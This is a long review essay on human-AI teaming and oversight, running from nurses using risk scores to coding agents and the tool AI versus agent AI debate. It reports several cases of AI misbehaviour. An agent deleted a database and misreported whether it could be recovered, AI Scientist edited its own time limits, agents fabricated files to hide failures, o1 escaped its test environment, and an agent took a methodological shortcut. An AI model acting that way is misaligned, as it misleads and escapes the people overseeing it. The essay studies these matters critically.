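Hollnagel and Woods thought it was more important to describe what the joint system does than how its parts interact, and they applied this idea to whole organizations as well as to one person with one machine. The Überlingen collision shows the value of studying a larger unit, because examining only the controller and his screen would leave out most of the explanation.

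*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) similarly criticizes research on automation, most of which studies one person with one machine on one narrow task. It cites a study of software for scheduling military transport. The options the software generated were usually out of date, partly because the commander's priorities kept changing. When planners could adjust the settings behind the options and add options of their own, they considered a wider range of solutions than they might have found alone.

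The French psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc also belongs to this tradition, but his *From human–machine interaction to human–machine cooperation* (2000) keeps the person and the machine distinct. As McCarthy summarizes him, a machine has know-how for its own task and also needs "some know-how-to-cooperate", which roughly means handling conflicts between its goals and the person's and making the person's job easier. *Cooperation between drivers and automation* applies Hoc's framework to cars. The driver and the automation pursue their own goals within a common task, and each can interfere with the other for better or worse. A lane-keeping system helps when it nudges a drifting driver back, but it gets in the way if it resists a driver steering around a cyclist.

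Hoc treats the machine as a second agent and studies how it and the human work together. This puts him closer to the teaming researchers than to Hollnagel and Woods, so the third position is less unified than its name suggests.

McCarthy admits there are few measurable examples of a person and a machine together doing better than either alone. He describes one from chemistry, in which people predicted the properties of compounds correctly about 66 per cent of the time and an algorithm about 72 per cent. When the chemists' intuition guided which data the algorithm gathered, accuracy rose to about 76 per cent. The chemists had a different job from the algorithm instead of checking its answers, which fits Woods's argument that how the parts are arranged matters as much as the parts themselves.

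### Rayo's objection to both labels

In McCarthy's forum discussion, Michael Rayo, an engineer at Ohio State University who works on hospital alarms, explained why he objects to both labels. On "teammate", he mostly repeated other people's warning that machines are not human and that designers should not think of them as human teammates. McCarthy's review says more directly that the teaming camp sometimes blurs the line between human teammates and machines that cooperate. That is a fair criticism of anyone who expects a machine to have human team skills, but it has little force against Cooke, who compared machine teammates to another species.

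Rayo's objection to "tool" is stronger. He wrote that a machine that processes data and presents an output, which some people call making an inference, is "in a different league" from one that does not. A machine that does can frame a problem, make events easier or harder to notice, and change how much people need to coordinate. For example, a nurse who sees a 12 per cent risk beside a patient's name may read the rest of the chart as that of a fairly healthy person.

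His dividing line is too broad, since a pocket calculator also processes data and presents an output. The line should probably depend on whether the output affects a judgment that the user can't easily check. Still, the objection exposes a gap in Shneiderman's interface rules, which mostly help users predict, follow and undo what a machine does, because users can't undo having read a prediction.

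Rayo prefers to start from "joint activity". The designer lists what the work requires, such as detecting events, making sense of them, responding and coordinating, and then plans how people and machines will do each part together. His minimum requirements for the machine, including the Basic Compact, come from the team-player paper, so although he rejects the label "teammate", he keeps much of what teaming researchers ask for.

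He and his colleagues were also drafting about twenty more detailed rules. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the first on a preliminary list is that a machine should show people where its output doesn't match the world, even when it can't detect the mismatch itself. One way is to display the underlying data next to the machine's conclusion, so people can see when the two disagree. The Ohio State group has tested a display like this with nurses.

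### Testing the pair

Since 2020 the group has used a method it calls joint activity testing. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, explain that it measures how people perform across a range of increasingly difficult cases when the AI does well, moderately or badly. A test goes roughly as follows:

1. The researchers collect cases with known outcomes, from routine to very hard. They include some that the AI gets right and some that it gets badly wrong.
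2. They prepare several versions of the display, one of them without AI.
3. People who do the job, or are training for it, work through the cases.
4. The researchers score what each person decides with each version. They don't score the AI's output separately and stop there.
5. They plot the scores against the difficulty of the case or the quality of the AI's advice, with one line for each version.

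If the line for the version with AI is above the one for the version without it, the AI helps with that kind of case. If the AI line falls steeply as the advice gets worse, the pair is brittle. McCarthy says the group also uses these graphs to judge "extensibility", which is roughly how well a pair can stretch to meet demands beyond the ordinary ones.

Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) proposes two minimum requirements for AI in such settings. Developers should test people and AI together, and they should cover the full range from strong to weak AI performance. Morey and colleagues add that developers should not rely on patching each failure the tests uncover, since every test misses some weaknesses and a patch can create new ones. They would rather help people recognize and recover from unanticipated mistakes. They admit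 that their method is slower and more expensive than running an algorithm on a benchmark, and that it takes expertise to plan.

### Nurses and a solid red bar

For their largest test, the researchers recruited 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient, on a scale up to 10. A good performance meant high concern for patients who went on to have an emergency and low concern for the others. Participants always saw the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other details. The researchers varied the help that came with them:

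- no AI;
- an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care;
- AI annotations that highlighted relevant data;
- both the prediction and the annotations.

Morey and colleagues report that participants did 53 to 67 per cent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect, and adding them to the predictions made no significant difference.

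A loss can exceed 100 per cent if the score is the gap between a person's concern for emergency patients and for everyone else. Someone who rates emergencies at 8 and the others at 3 has a gap of 5. If misleading predictions change those ratings to 5 and 6, the gap is −1, a fall of 120 per cent. That person would score higher, at 0, by giving every patient the same rating.

The average would hide most of this. Suppose an aid produced only its best and worst effects, a gain of 60 per cent or a loss of 108 per cent. If it misled people in 36 cases out of 100, the gains and losses would cancel out. A hospital that looked only at the average would conclude that the aid made no difference, although it had changed the assessment of every patient.

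The researchers had some reason to expect people and AI to complement each other, because the algorithm struggled with cases that participants found easy on their own. Instead, misleading predictions led people to misjudge those easy cases too. Follow-up analysis suggested that participants could not reliably tell when the AI was wrong. Morey and colleagues argue that participants had not simply stopped trying, and think the prediction changed how they thought about the patient. That supports Rayo's objection to the term "tool", although ratings of concern are only indirect evidence of how someone was thinking.

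The annotations came closest to following the rule about showing people where the machine's output does not fit the situation. Some of them highlighted data that did not support the AI's prediction, but people followed the prediction anyway. Rayo told Ohio State University that the indicator, a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". This is a problem for any design that relies on explanations to correct a confident mistake, whether its makers call it a tool or a teammate.

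The study is large for this field, since most of the group's earlier projects had 20 to 30 participants, but its twelve licensed nurses are too few to show how experienced staff behave. Morey and colleagues say other studies have found no reliable link between years of experience and recovering from AI mistakes. Participants also couldn't visit the patient, speak to a colleague or check again an hour later. The percentages describe the extremes across ten cases, so they don't show how often a misleading prediction would cause harm on a ward.

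A trial of a different system had more hopeful results. CONCERN, developed at Columbia University, uses what nurses record about their patients to predict which ones are deteriorating. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, patients monitored by CONCERN were roughly 25 per cent more likely to move to intensive care than patients who had usual care, and their risk of death was lower. The design suits the joint view well because the software lets others see nurses' suspicions. But a trial of this kind measures average outcomes. Finding out what staff do when CONCERN wrongly rates a patient as safe would take a joint activity test.

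### Xu and Gao's combination

Xu and Gao (2024), in *Applying HCAI in Developing Effective Human-AI Teaming*, try to combine the third position with human-centered AI. Their framework, human-AI joint cognitive systems, represents the person and the AI as two cognitive agents. Each perceives a situation, understands it and predicts what will happen next, the three stages in Endsley's theory of situation awareness. The agents share goals, trust, decisions and control, but people lead the team and keep the ultimate authority. Xu and Gao hope this design will allow an AI teammate without the loss of human control that Shneiderman fears.

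They apply the framework to self-driving cars. They say current designs leave the driver in an "unsustainable" supervisory role, and they would have driver and car drive together instead. They want the division of work to change with circumstances, and each to keep track of what the other knows. People would have final control in an emergency, even if that meant steering a fully automated car remotely over a mobile network.

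This last step is the weakest part of the proposal. Bainbridge explained why someone who has not been controlling a process would struggle to take it over in an emergency, and a remote operator would have even less time to understand the road. The nurse study gives another reason for doubt, because participants had complete authority over their ratings and still made mistakes by following the AI.

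Xu and Gao also write of "shared responsibilities" between driver and car. They may only mean shared tasks, but Shneiderman objects to this ambiguity. Xu and Gao's framework is also in some tension with its other source, the work of Hollnagel and Woods, who were more interested in what the joint system achieves than in how its parts process information. Xu and Gao model the AI's information processing on a person's and recommend imitating mature human teamwork. They say the framework needs further work and validation, and they report no experiment with it.

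### Who answers for the whole

Woods said the human problem solver should be in charge. He noted that people who refer a problem to a human specialist usually hand over both the authority to decide and the responsibility for the result, but they keep the responsibility when a computer proposes solutions.

Treating the pair as one unit does not put the person in charge, however. A designer who cared only about the joint score would remove the nurse whenever the software did better alone. The score also depends on a value judgment about how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary visit to the bedside. Nurses, patients and hospital managers might each choose a different balance, and someone has to choose one before a test can measure performance.

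Treating the person and the machine as one system also makes it harder to say who is to blame. A court can't fine a joint cognitive system, so after an accident it has to judge the nurse, the hospital and the manufacturer separately. Some researchers in Hoc's tradition treat authority as part of the design, including Millot, Vanderhaegen and Debernard (2017), in *Authority and Cooperation between Humans and Machines*. But evidence on what happens after a failure is scarce. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review, included 13 reports, only two of which evaluated nurses and AI in live work, and found no study of accountability or redress after an AI error.

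Joint testing can still help settle responsibility, because it shows which mistakes an organization could have foreseen. If a hospital has test results showing that trained staff usually follow a misleading prediction, it can hardly blame only the nurse who followed one. Such results would have protected some of Elish's operators, whose employers could present predictable human behaviour as a personal failing. A hospital could avoid having this evidence by never running the test, so regulators would probably have to require it. Morey and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act's article on human oversight and the US government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk both call for people to oversee AI, but neither calls for examining how AI affects those people's decisions.

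The third position works better as a common test for the other two than as a replacement for them. It can show that an arrangement is bad, and Rayo's rules may help designers avoid some bad arrangements, but someone still has to think of the alternatives. McCarthy already judges systems by their joint performance while keeping "teammate" as his design metaphor.

The nurse study tested only a tool-like display, which showed a number and left every decision to the nurse. It did not test a version that behaved more like a colleague, for example by asking for the nurse's own rating before revealing its prediction, or by pointing out which of the nurse's observations it had not taken into account. Testing such a version on the same ten cases would show whether nurses caught more of its mistakes.

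## Do supertool principles fit generative AI agents?

The nurses in the Ohio State study made every decision themselves, but someone who uses an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software, hands over many small decisions and may see only the result. Shneiderman developed his principles with cameras, elevators and surgical robots in mind. The designers of those machines know in advance what the machines can do, but nobody can list in advance everything an agent built on a large language model can do.

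Coding agents are a good test of supertool principles because programmers could preview, compare and undo changes long before AI wrote any code. An agent that books holidays has none of those advantages. Researchers already treat working with coding agents as supervisory control. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), for example, starts from Sheridan's framework, observes developers using coding agents on their own tasks, and has them draw diagrams of how they supervise the agents.

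### One request, from start to finish

A programmer using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, types a request in ordinary language, and the agent reads the project's files, writes code and runs commands until it finishes or gets stuck. For example, a programmer at an imaginary online shop types, "Let customers change the email address on their account." The table compares what the agent offers her with seven supertool principles. A diff shows exactly which lines of code have changed.

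| Principle | What the agent offers | Is it met? |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | A written plan at the start, a diff at the end | Yes, but the agent may depart from the plan |
| Selection | She edits the plan, then allows or refuses single commands | Yes for the plan, only in form for commands |
| Predictability | The same request can produce different code each time | No |
| Visible progress | A running log of files, commands and messages | Only in form |
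| Interruption | A key that stops the agent | Only in form, unless she is watching |
| Undo | Version control, which can restore earlier files | Yes for files, no for sent emails |
| Audit log | A record of commands and changes | Yes for actions, no for reasons |

Her request leaves out a lot, including whether the shop should send a warning to the old address. The warning matters because a thief who gets into an account may change the address first. A form with tick boxes could have reminded her. An open-ended request lets her ask for things no designer anticipated, but the agent has to fill the gaps. Passi and Singh (2026) say in *The Oversight Fallacy* that people who use agents delegate discretion as well as action, because the agent also works out how to reach the goal.

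She can ask for a plan before the agent changes anything. It proposes a form, a new field in the customer database, a confirmation email and some tests. She notices that the plan doesn't include a warning to the old address and adds one. This is close to what Shneiderman means by preview and selection, and experienced developers seem to work this way. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) combines 13 field observations with a survey of 99 experienced developers, and finds that they plan before implementing and check everything the agents produce.

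A plan is a weaker preview than a route on a map, though, because the agent makes many of its decisions later, while it writes the code. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) studies the rules of thumb developers adopt to cope with this uncertainty. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) mentions two of them: treating the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do, and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

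The predictability principle fits worst. If the programmer makes the same request tomorrow, she may get a different design. Elevator passengers can't predict the algorithm either, but they know which floor they will reach. She can get some of that certainty by writing tests first. The tests specify part of the result and leave the method open, but they cover only what she thought of.

The user can watch the agent's log while it works. Passi and Singh describe a run in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. A person can see all of that and still not know whether anything is going wrong. The stop key has the same weakness, since the user has to know when to press it.

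Version control makes code changes easy to undo, but it doesn't help if the agent tests the confirmation email on the shop's real mailing list. An agent can also misinform the user about whether an action can be undone. In 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database and told him that he could not restore it, although he later found that he could. Designers can make more actions reversible, for instance by giving the agent a copy of the database and a dummy mail server. They can't do this for every action, because the shop eventually wants to send real emails.

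At the end the agent opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes into the shop's main code. A colleague can read the diff before accepting the changes. The diff is an excellent supertool display, and it is older than coding agents. But readers miss things in a long diff. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), 13 of 21 experienced users of coding agents worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 worried about losing their own understanding of the code.

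If a customer loses an account six months later, investigators can find the faulty line and the command that produced it, but they will have more trouble finding out why the agent wrote it. A language model can produce an explanation on request, though Passi and Singh warn that such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

### Approving without reading

Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

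Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless and an attentive programmer would approve them too.

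An experiment gives better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time. Early in a session they refused about 17 per cent, and after 50 or more prompts about 5 per cent. Anthropic then ran the same commands past "auto mode", an automatic check that blocks actions it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The totals that Anthropic published imply these four groups:

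| | Automatic check blocked the command | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

In this experiment, the automatic check alone caught 937 dangerous commands. If the testers had also reviewed everything, the total would have risen only to 943.

One reason for caution is that Anthropic sells the product and benefits if agents run longer without interruption. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, but knowing that someone was evaluating them might have made them more careful. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the check would have blocked in the same test. Its figures from real use also favour auto mode, but they are weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3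 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. This seems compatible with human control, because auto mode is something like the interlocks Shneiderman approves of, which block dangerous actions. It takes over the checking of individual actions, which people do badly, and leaves them to review the plan and the final diff. Phone cameras divide the work in the same way. People do seem to think about plans, since they reject many of them.

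An interlock has to be something the agent can't ignore or change. Withholding a password from the agent meets this requirement, but an instruction in a prompt or an editable file doesn't. Passi and Singh describe tests of The AI Scientist, a Sakana AI system that runs research projects by itself. The testers limited how long each experiment could run. When experiments exceeded the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend it instead of making the experiments faster. In 2026, AI laboratories also reported several cases in which their own agents went beyond what people had authorized, in some cases acting against other organizations' systems.

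### Long runs and several agents

Supervision gets harder as runs get longer. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarizes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which the longest uninterrupted runs lasted more than forty minutes. Experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted more often. They may have learned to watch for trouble instead of checking everything, which would be sensible, but we can't judge from the frequency of interruptions whether they came at the right moments.

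The self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight and reviews the finished work in the morning, according to Anthropic. Staff who are asleep can't use a stop key to interrupt the agents.

People also run several agents at once. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes a developer named Kai, who usually has three or four sessions open and checks in when he needs to. If each agent finished a change every hour and a careful review took half an hour, reviewing the work of two agents would take all of a developer's time. Four agents would produce two hours of review for every hour he worked, so he would have to skim or let changes pile up. Kai does slow down when his work affects other teams, and he reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code one by one.

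Developers don't want constant interruptions either. In the *Hedwig* survey, 11 of the 21 users preferred check-ins at important milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. But in an open-ended task, the agent will often have to decide what counts as a milestone or a risk.

### What oversight does to the overseer

Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, had already argued in a 2025 paper with Avijit Ghosh, Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. They ranked systems by how much control people give up. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Further up, the model chooses which tools to use and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code by itself, without preset limits.

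They then considered values such as safety, privacy and security at each level, and concluded that the risks to people grow as users give up control. One of their examples was a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed about 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching. People discovered the error by comparing warning systems. Mitchell and her co-authors recommended agents that leave people some control.

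In the permission experiment, replacing a human check with an automatic one made the agent safer, so the claim that risk grows with autonomy needs a qualification. This doesn't refute the paper, since an automatic check still limits the agent. But it suggests considering how much an agent may do separately from whether a person or a program enforces the limit.

In their August 2026 paper, Mitchell, Ghosh and Samir Passi examine what happens when people have control in name only, and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue their own goal while also monitoring the agent for safety, tracking plans, tool calls and intermediate results that arrive faster than anyone can read them. The longer they use the agent, the less they practise the skills they would need to catch its mistakes, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators.

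They also describe a feedback loop. Companies train and evaluate agents partly on signals from users, including approval. If a tired user approves a plan because it is short and confident, and the company counts that approval as success, training will favour short, confident plans, whether or not the company intends it. Those plans are even easier to approve without thinking.

The argument combines a drop in attention within a session with a loss of skill over months, and the evidence for the first is stronger. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's experiment is a good example of the drop in attention. For skill loss, the paper relies partly on the colonoscopy study, whose results have other possible explanations, and on a small brain-scan study of people writing essays. A tired person needs a break, while someone who has lost a skill needs practice without the AI.

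Mitchell and colleagues recommend both, along with several changes to the software:

- People record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.
- At important moments the software asks what assumption an approval rests on.
- The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents it for review as a whole.
- Managers plant known errors to check whether reviewers catch them.

Airport security staff already work under the last of these when software adds images of fake weapons to real luggage X-rays. The permission experiment used much the same method.

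Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorize. To the objection that better explanations will solve the problem, they reply that explanations help only people who still have the energy and knowledge to assess them. The third objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on the preferences of worn-out users might make things worse. A weakness of their own proposal is that it adds friction, and they admit that people may dislike systems that make them think more. They also have not tested their inventory of ideas from many fields as a whole.

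### The fly that stood in for the group

Passi and Singh, who work with the research institute Data & Society, observed a computational biology laboratory whose members test agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on ordinary research tasks. One task used data from videos of fruit flies filmed while a small light turned on and off. The agent had to calculate each fly's speed with the light on and with it off, then average the results across the flies.

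The agent's answer was within the permitted margin, so an automatic check marked it correct. When the researchers read through the agent's steps, they found that it had used one fly with plenty of data to represent the whole group. By luck, that fly moved at about the average speed. Ryo, the lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With different flies, the same shortcut could easily have given a wrong answer.

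This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to control an agent only through its results. A thermostat's owner can feel whether the room is warm, but a scientist can't tell whether an average is right just by looking at it. Passi and Singh therefore argue that timely intervention depends on knowing what the system can do, observing what it is doing, and having real control over it. In the systems they examined, builders mostly offered pause buttons and approval prompts and neglected users' knowledge and observation of the system.

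In their best example of good observation, which is quite close to a supertool, the task was to label when a fly's leg is on the ground and when it is swinging. Ryo plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over two seconds. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls, and he could see at a glance whether something had gone wrong early in the analysis. Other errors didn't show up in the plot. For example, some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that mixes them up shifts every label by one video frame, but the plot still looks reasonable.

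Making the plot required an expert who knew how flies walk. Shneiderman's displays usually come from designers who know the task in advance, whereas a general-purpose agent might analyse flies in the morning and tax records in the afternoon. Passi and Singh suggest letting people click on part of an output to see the steps that produced it, an approach that would depend less on the subject.

Passi and colleagues studied one laboratory whose members examine agents for a living, so ordinary users probably notice less. Passi also co-wrote the Mitchell paper and the study of developers' rules of thumb, so these three sources are not independent.

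### Beginners with two commercial agents

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) reviewed how companies marketed 102 AI agent products and sorted the advertised uses into operating other software, creating documents, and finding or analysing information. They then recruited 31 people who had never used an AI agent and gave each of them two of three 20-minute tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and working out how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. Participants used Manus or OpenAI's Operator, both general-purpose agents.

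Most people managed the tasks and were impressed. On a standard usability questionnaire with a maximum score of 100, most combinations of agent and task averaged between 70 and 90. The researchers still found five barriers:

- People did not know what the agents could do, so writing a prompt felt like gambling.
- The agents expected trust, including account passwords, before they had earned it.
- They did not adapt to how closely each person wanted to be involved.
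- They produced too much text. "It's just non-stop spewing," said one participant.
- They did not recognize their own limits, and sometimes repeated a failing step.

Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, and many did not realize that anything had failed, because Operator often froze without showing a message. One participant, who knew little about bats, asked for slides about them. The agent produced slides suited to an expert, a series of pictures with hardly any text.

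The good scores are compatible with the long list of problems, because the researchers chose tasks they knew the agents could do, and participants may have rated the agents generously because they were new. Participants were all in the United States, and most used generative AI every day. Both agents date from 2025, and OpenAI has since merged Operator into ChatGPT, so newer agents probably make fewer of these errors.

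Both sides can cite the results. Shome and colleagues recommend templates and lists of options, so that people can recognize what they want instead of remembering it, which is standard advice for tools. But they also say the agents worked like "lone wolf" mercenaries rather than partners with complementary skills, and they want agents that ask better questions and detect when they are stuck.

### A control panel beside the prompt

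Shneiderman now makes a similar recommendation about options. In his *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI* (2026), he accepts that people will often begin with a request in ordinary language, but he wants the software to add a panel of buttons, menus, tick boxes and sliders that shows them their options. He says ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles that most users don't know about. His proposed interface lists goals, styles, tones and formats, and the AI can set the defaults and recommend choices.

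He has kept his main position, telling the information scientist Chirag Shah that AI "is just a tool (or a supertool)" and that the word "agent" causes many misconceptions. Shah, who also thinks that "human-AI collaboration" misrepresents what happens, objected that a hammer, unlike AI, doesn't change what its users believe they know or make them less motivated to learn. Shah added that "supertool" captures this difference well and that he wished he had used the word. He suggested a competition to design a search interface that is useful and also better for learning than an empty prompt window.

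A panel would have helped the programmer at the online shop. The software could have read her request and offered checkboxes for confirming the new address, warning the old one, and allowing changes to the database. Some coding agents already ask multiple-choice questions before they start. A panel would also be a good way to set limits, because "may not send email" is clearer as a switch than as a sentence in a long prompt.

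Shneiderman's examples in the note are restaurant bookings, flights, hotels, shopping and chatbot answers, all tasks where a person makes a few choices and soon sees a result. A panel at the start can't cover what an agent discovers later. Suppose Claude Code finds after an hour that a third of the shop's customers sign in through Google and have no separate address to change. Someone has to realize this matters and stop to ask. Teaming researchers would say that software that adapts its plan therefore needs the skills of a team player, including drawing attention to a problem at the right moment and warning people before it fails.

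They have a point, and the people whose Operator session froze without a message would probably agree. But a team player's warnings depend on how well it knows itself and how honestly it reports. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files or using sources that nobody had asked for. A designer should therefore build the agent to ask and warn, and also set limits that work when it doesn't. Claude Code's permission check combines the two. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user, and after three blocks in a row the software returns to manual approval.

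### An assistant that works on its user

Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist known for early work on augmented reality, has a different objection to calling such systems tools. In a 2023 paper on what he called the manipulation problem, he described a conversational system with a persuasive goal that makes an argument, observes how the person reacts, adjusts its approach and tries again. A thermostat uses the same kind of loop to control a room's temperature, but this system uses it to influence a person. In his view, a conversational assistant that does this is not a tool. A tool strengthens what the user does, while this system also influences what the user wants.

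Whether software deliberately manipulates people seems to depend on whose goal it serves. A navigation app could also send drivers past restaurants that pay for the traffic, and most people would call it a dishonest tool. Rosenberg's objection is harder to answer when no one intends the influence. Shneiderman's own note discusses a study by Myra Cheng and colleagues, which found that people who received flattering AI responses became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or repair a relationship. They also rated the flattering responses as better. A control panel with a slider for agreeableness might not help those users, because many of them would turn it up.

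This is a small risk for the programmer, since her code either works or doesn't, but it is greater when she asks the agent whether her design is good.

### Control rooms for agents

People who supervise many agents need something like Shneiderman's control centers, and software companies have started to sell them. In October 2025, GitHub announced a "mission control" where developers can assign work to several agents and track it. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced a desktop app for Codex as a "command center for agents". Microsoft offers company administrators a similar product that lists agents and what each may access.

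These products help people find their agents and see what they are doing. Passi and Singh recommend that employers go further and specify who may stop an agent, withdraw its passwords, make it repeat a task or contest its output. Employers should also define in advance what counts as an incident, including a right answer reached by a bad method, and secure access to the records before they buy. Reviewers need time set aside for the work, rather than having to fit it around a full job.

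Mitchell and colleagues also suggest staffing practices that resemble a control room's. Several people would supervise long or high-stakes runs in shifts, with enforced breaks. Reviewers would rotate between work with and without AI, and nobody would approve output they benefit from. "Guardian agents" could watch for signs of inattention in reviewers, such as approvals that get faster while the changes get longer. This is surveillance of employees, as the paper acknowledges, and an employer could use the data to judge their performance.

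These proposals lack a limit on traffic like the one used in air traffic control. An agent control room could cap the number of unreviewed changes waiting for each person and start no new tasks when the queue is full. At the online shop, some agents would then be idle for part of the day, and a manager who bought them to save time would have to accept that the work can go only as fast as someone can read it.

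## Will general-purpose AI stay a tool?

A company that makes its AI agents wait until someone has reviewed their work may lose business to a rival that reviews less of it. So even if Shneiderman is right that people are better off with tool-like AI, companies may stop building and buying it.

AI safety researchers, who study how to prevent advanced AI from doing serious harm, have debated a similar question since 2012, but they use "tool" in a narrower sense. Their "tool AI" only answers questions, and people carry out every action. Shneiderman's supertools and tele-bots may act as long as people stay in control, so some of them would not count as tool AI.

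| System | Does it only give answers? | Are people in control? |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation app | Yes | Yes |
| Perseverance rover | No, it drives | Yes, they set its goals and limits |
| Program that shows a nurse an unexplained risk score | Yes | Only in form, if the nurse can't check the score |
| Program that trades shares in microseconds | No | Only through limits they set beforehand |

Shneiderman worries about users who can't see or change what a machine is doing, while the safety researchers worry that a very capable machine might pursue a goal against people's wishes.

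### Answering without acting

Holden Karnofsky proposed tool AI while running GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why he would not recommend the institute, which hoped to work out how to give a superintelligent AI goals that suit humanity. He put the chance that such an AI would turn out disastrously at more than 90 per cent, even if experts had checked the design.

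Karnofsky pointed out that an agent and a tool can both start by calculating which action would best achieve some aim, given the available data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Google Maps, for example, scores many routes and shows the best one, and the driver can change the settings or ignore it. Since nearly all software could run this way, Karnofsky thought programmers could simply leave out the instruction to act.

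One objection was that a tool might need more data, and that collecting data is an action. Karnofsky replied that the tool could recommend what to collect. Over time, people could let it skip review for steps that had proved safe. That is sensible, but it gradually turns a tool into an agent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that "only make suggestions" sounds simple in English, but a programmer has to turn it into something exact. Suppose the software recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure a cancer. Nobody can confirm that by reading the sequence, so people would have to approve it on faith. If the programmers reward the software for plans that people understand and like, it may learn to mislead them. Yudkowsky also denied that most software makes suggestions. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without asking, as Shneiderman himself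 had pointed out in 1997.

Yudkowsky's main objection is weak when applied to a map, because a driver can see where the route goes. It is much stronger when applied to a system whose advice nobody can check, and Shneiderman's previews are also weak in that case. *Tools want to become agents* raises a further worry. Anyone who asks a tool AI for the best plan already has an unusually powerful resource, the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act.

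### Why tools might lose

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tool AI would not last even if it were safer, because agents are more profitable and better at learning.

The economic premise rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much faster a process gets when only one step speeds up. If an agent takes an hour to write a change and a programmer takes half an hour to review it, even an instantaneous agent would make the job only three times as fast, because the review would still take half an hour. As agents speed up, review accounts for more of the delay, and the company gains more by removing it, even if it catches some errors. Gwern adds that people want to arrive without driving, rather than get good advice about a route.

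He admits that regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters could slow the change, "but the pressure will always be there". Claude Code's automatic permission check is a good example of that pressure, although people can still review the plan and the final diff.

Gwern argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that chooses which data to study, how long to compute and which experiment to run next learns more from the same effort than one that doesn't make these choices. Medical researchers can save time in a similar way by checking a trial's results as they come in and stopping once the answer is clear. Gwern also offers a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, because it can choose not to act. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough experience to know when not to act.

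This premise is not enough to support Gwern's conclusion, because many of the actions he lists happen inside the computer, such as concentrating on one part of an image. A tool AI could do all of those and still leave people to send the emails. Language models also gained much of their ability by predicting text that people had already written. But companies have since trained models on tasks where they act and get feedback, such as writing code and running its tests, and the models have become much better at that work.

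*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It*, goes further than Gwern. It claims that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave like an agent, whether or not its engineers want that. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. A few incidents can't establish a general tendency, but they suggest that a company can't make a model behave like a tool just by calling it one.

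### Services and a "Scientist AI"

The engineer K. Eric Drexler doubted that companies would gain much from the most general kind of agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he imagined a large collection of AI services, each built for a task such as translation or circuit design. One service would develop new ones, so together they could eventually do anything a single general agent could. Some might be agents with limited jobs. Drexler reasoned that customers want the jobs done and have little to gain from packing every ability into one machine that rewrites itself and pursues its own goals.

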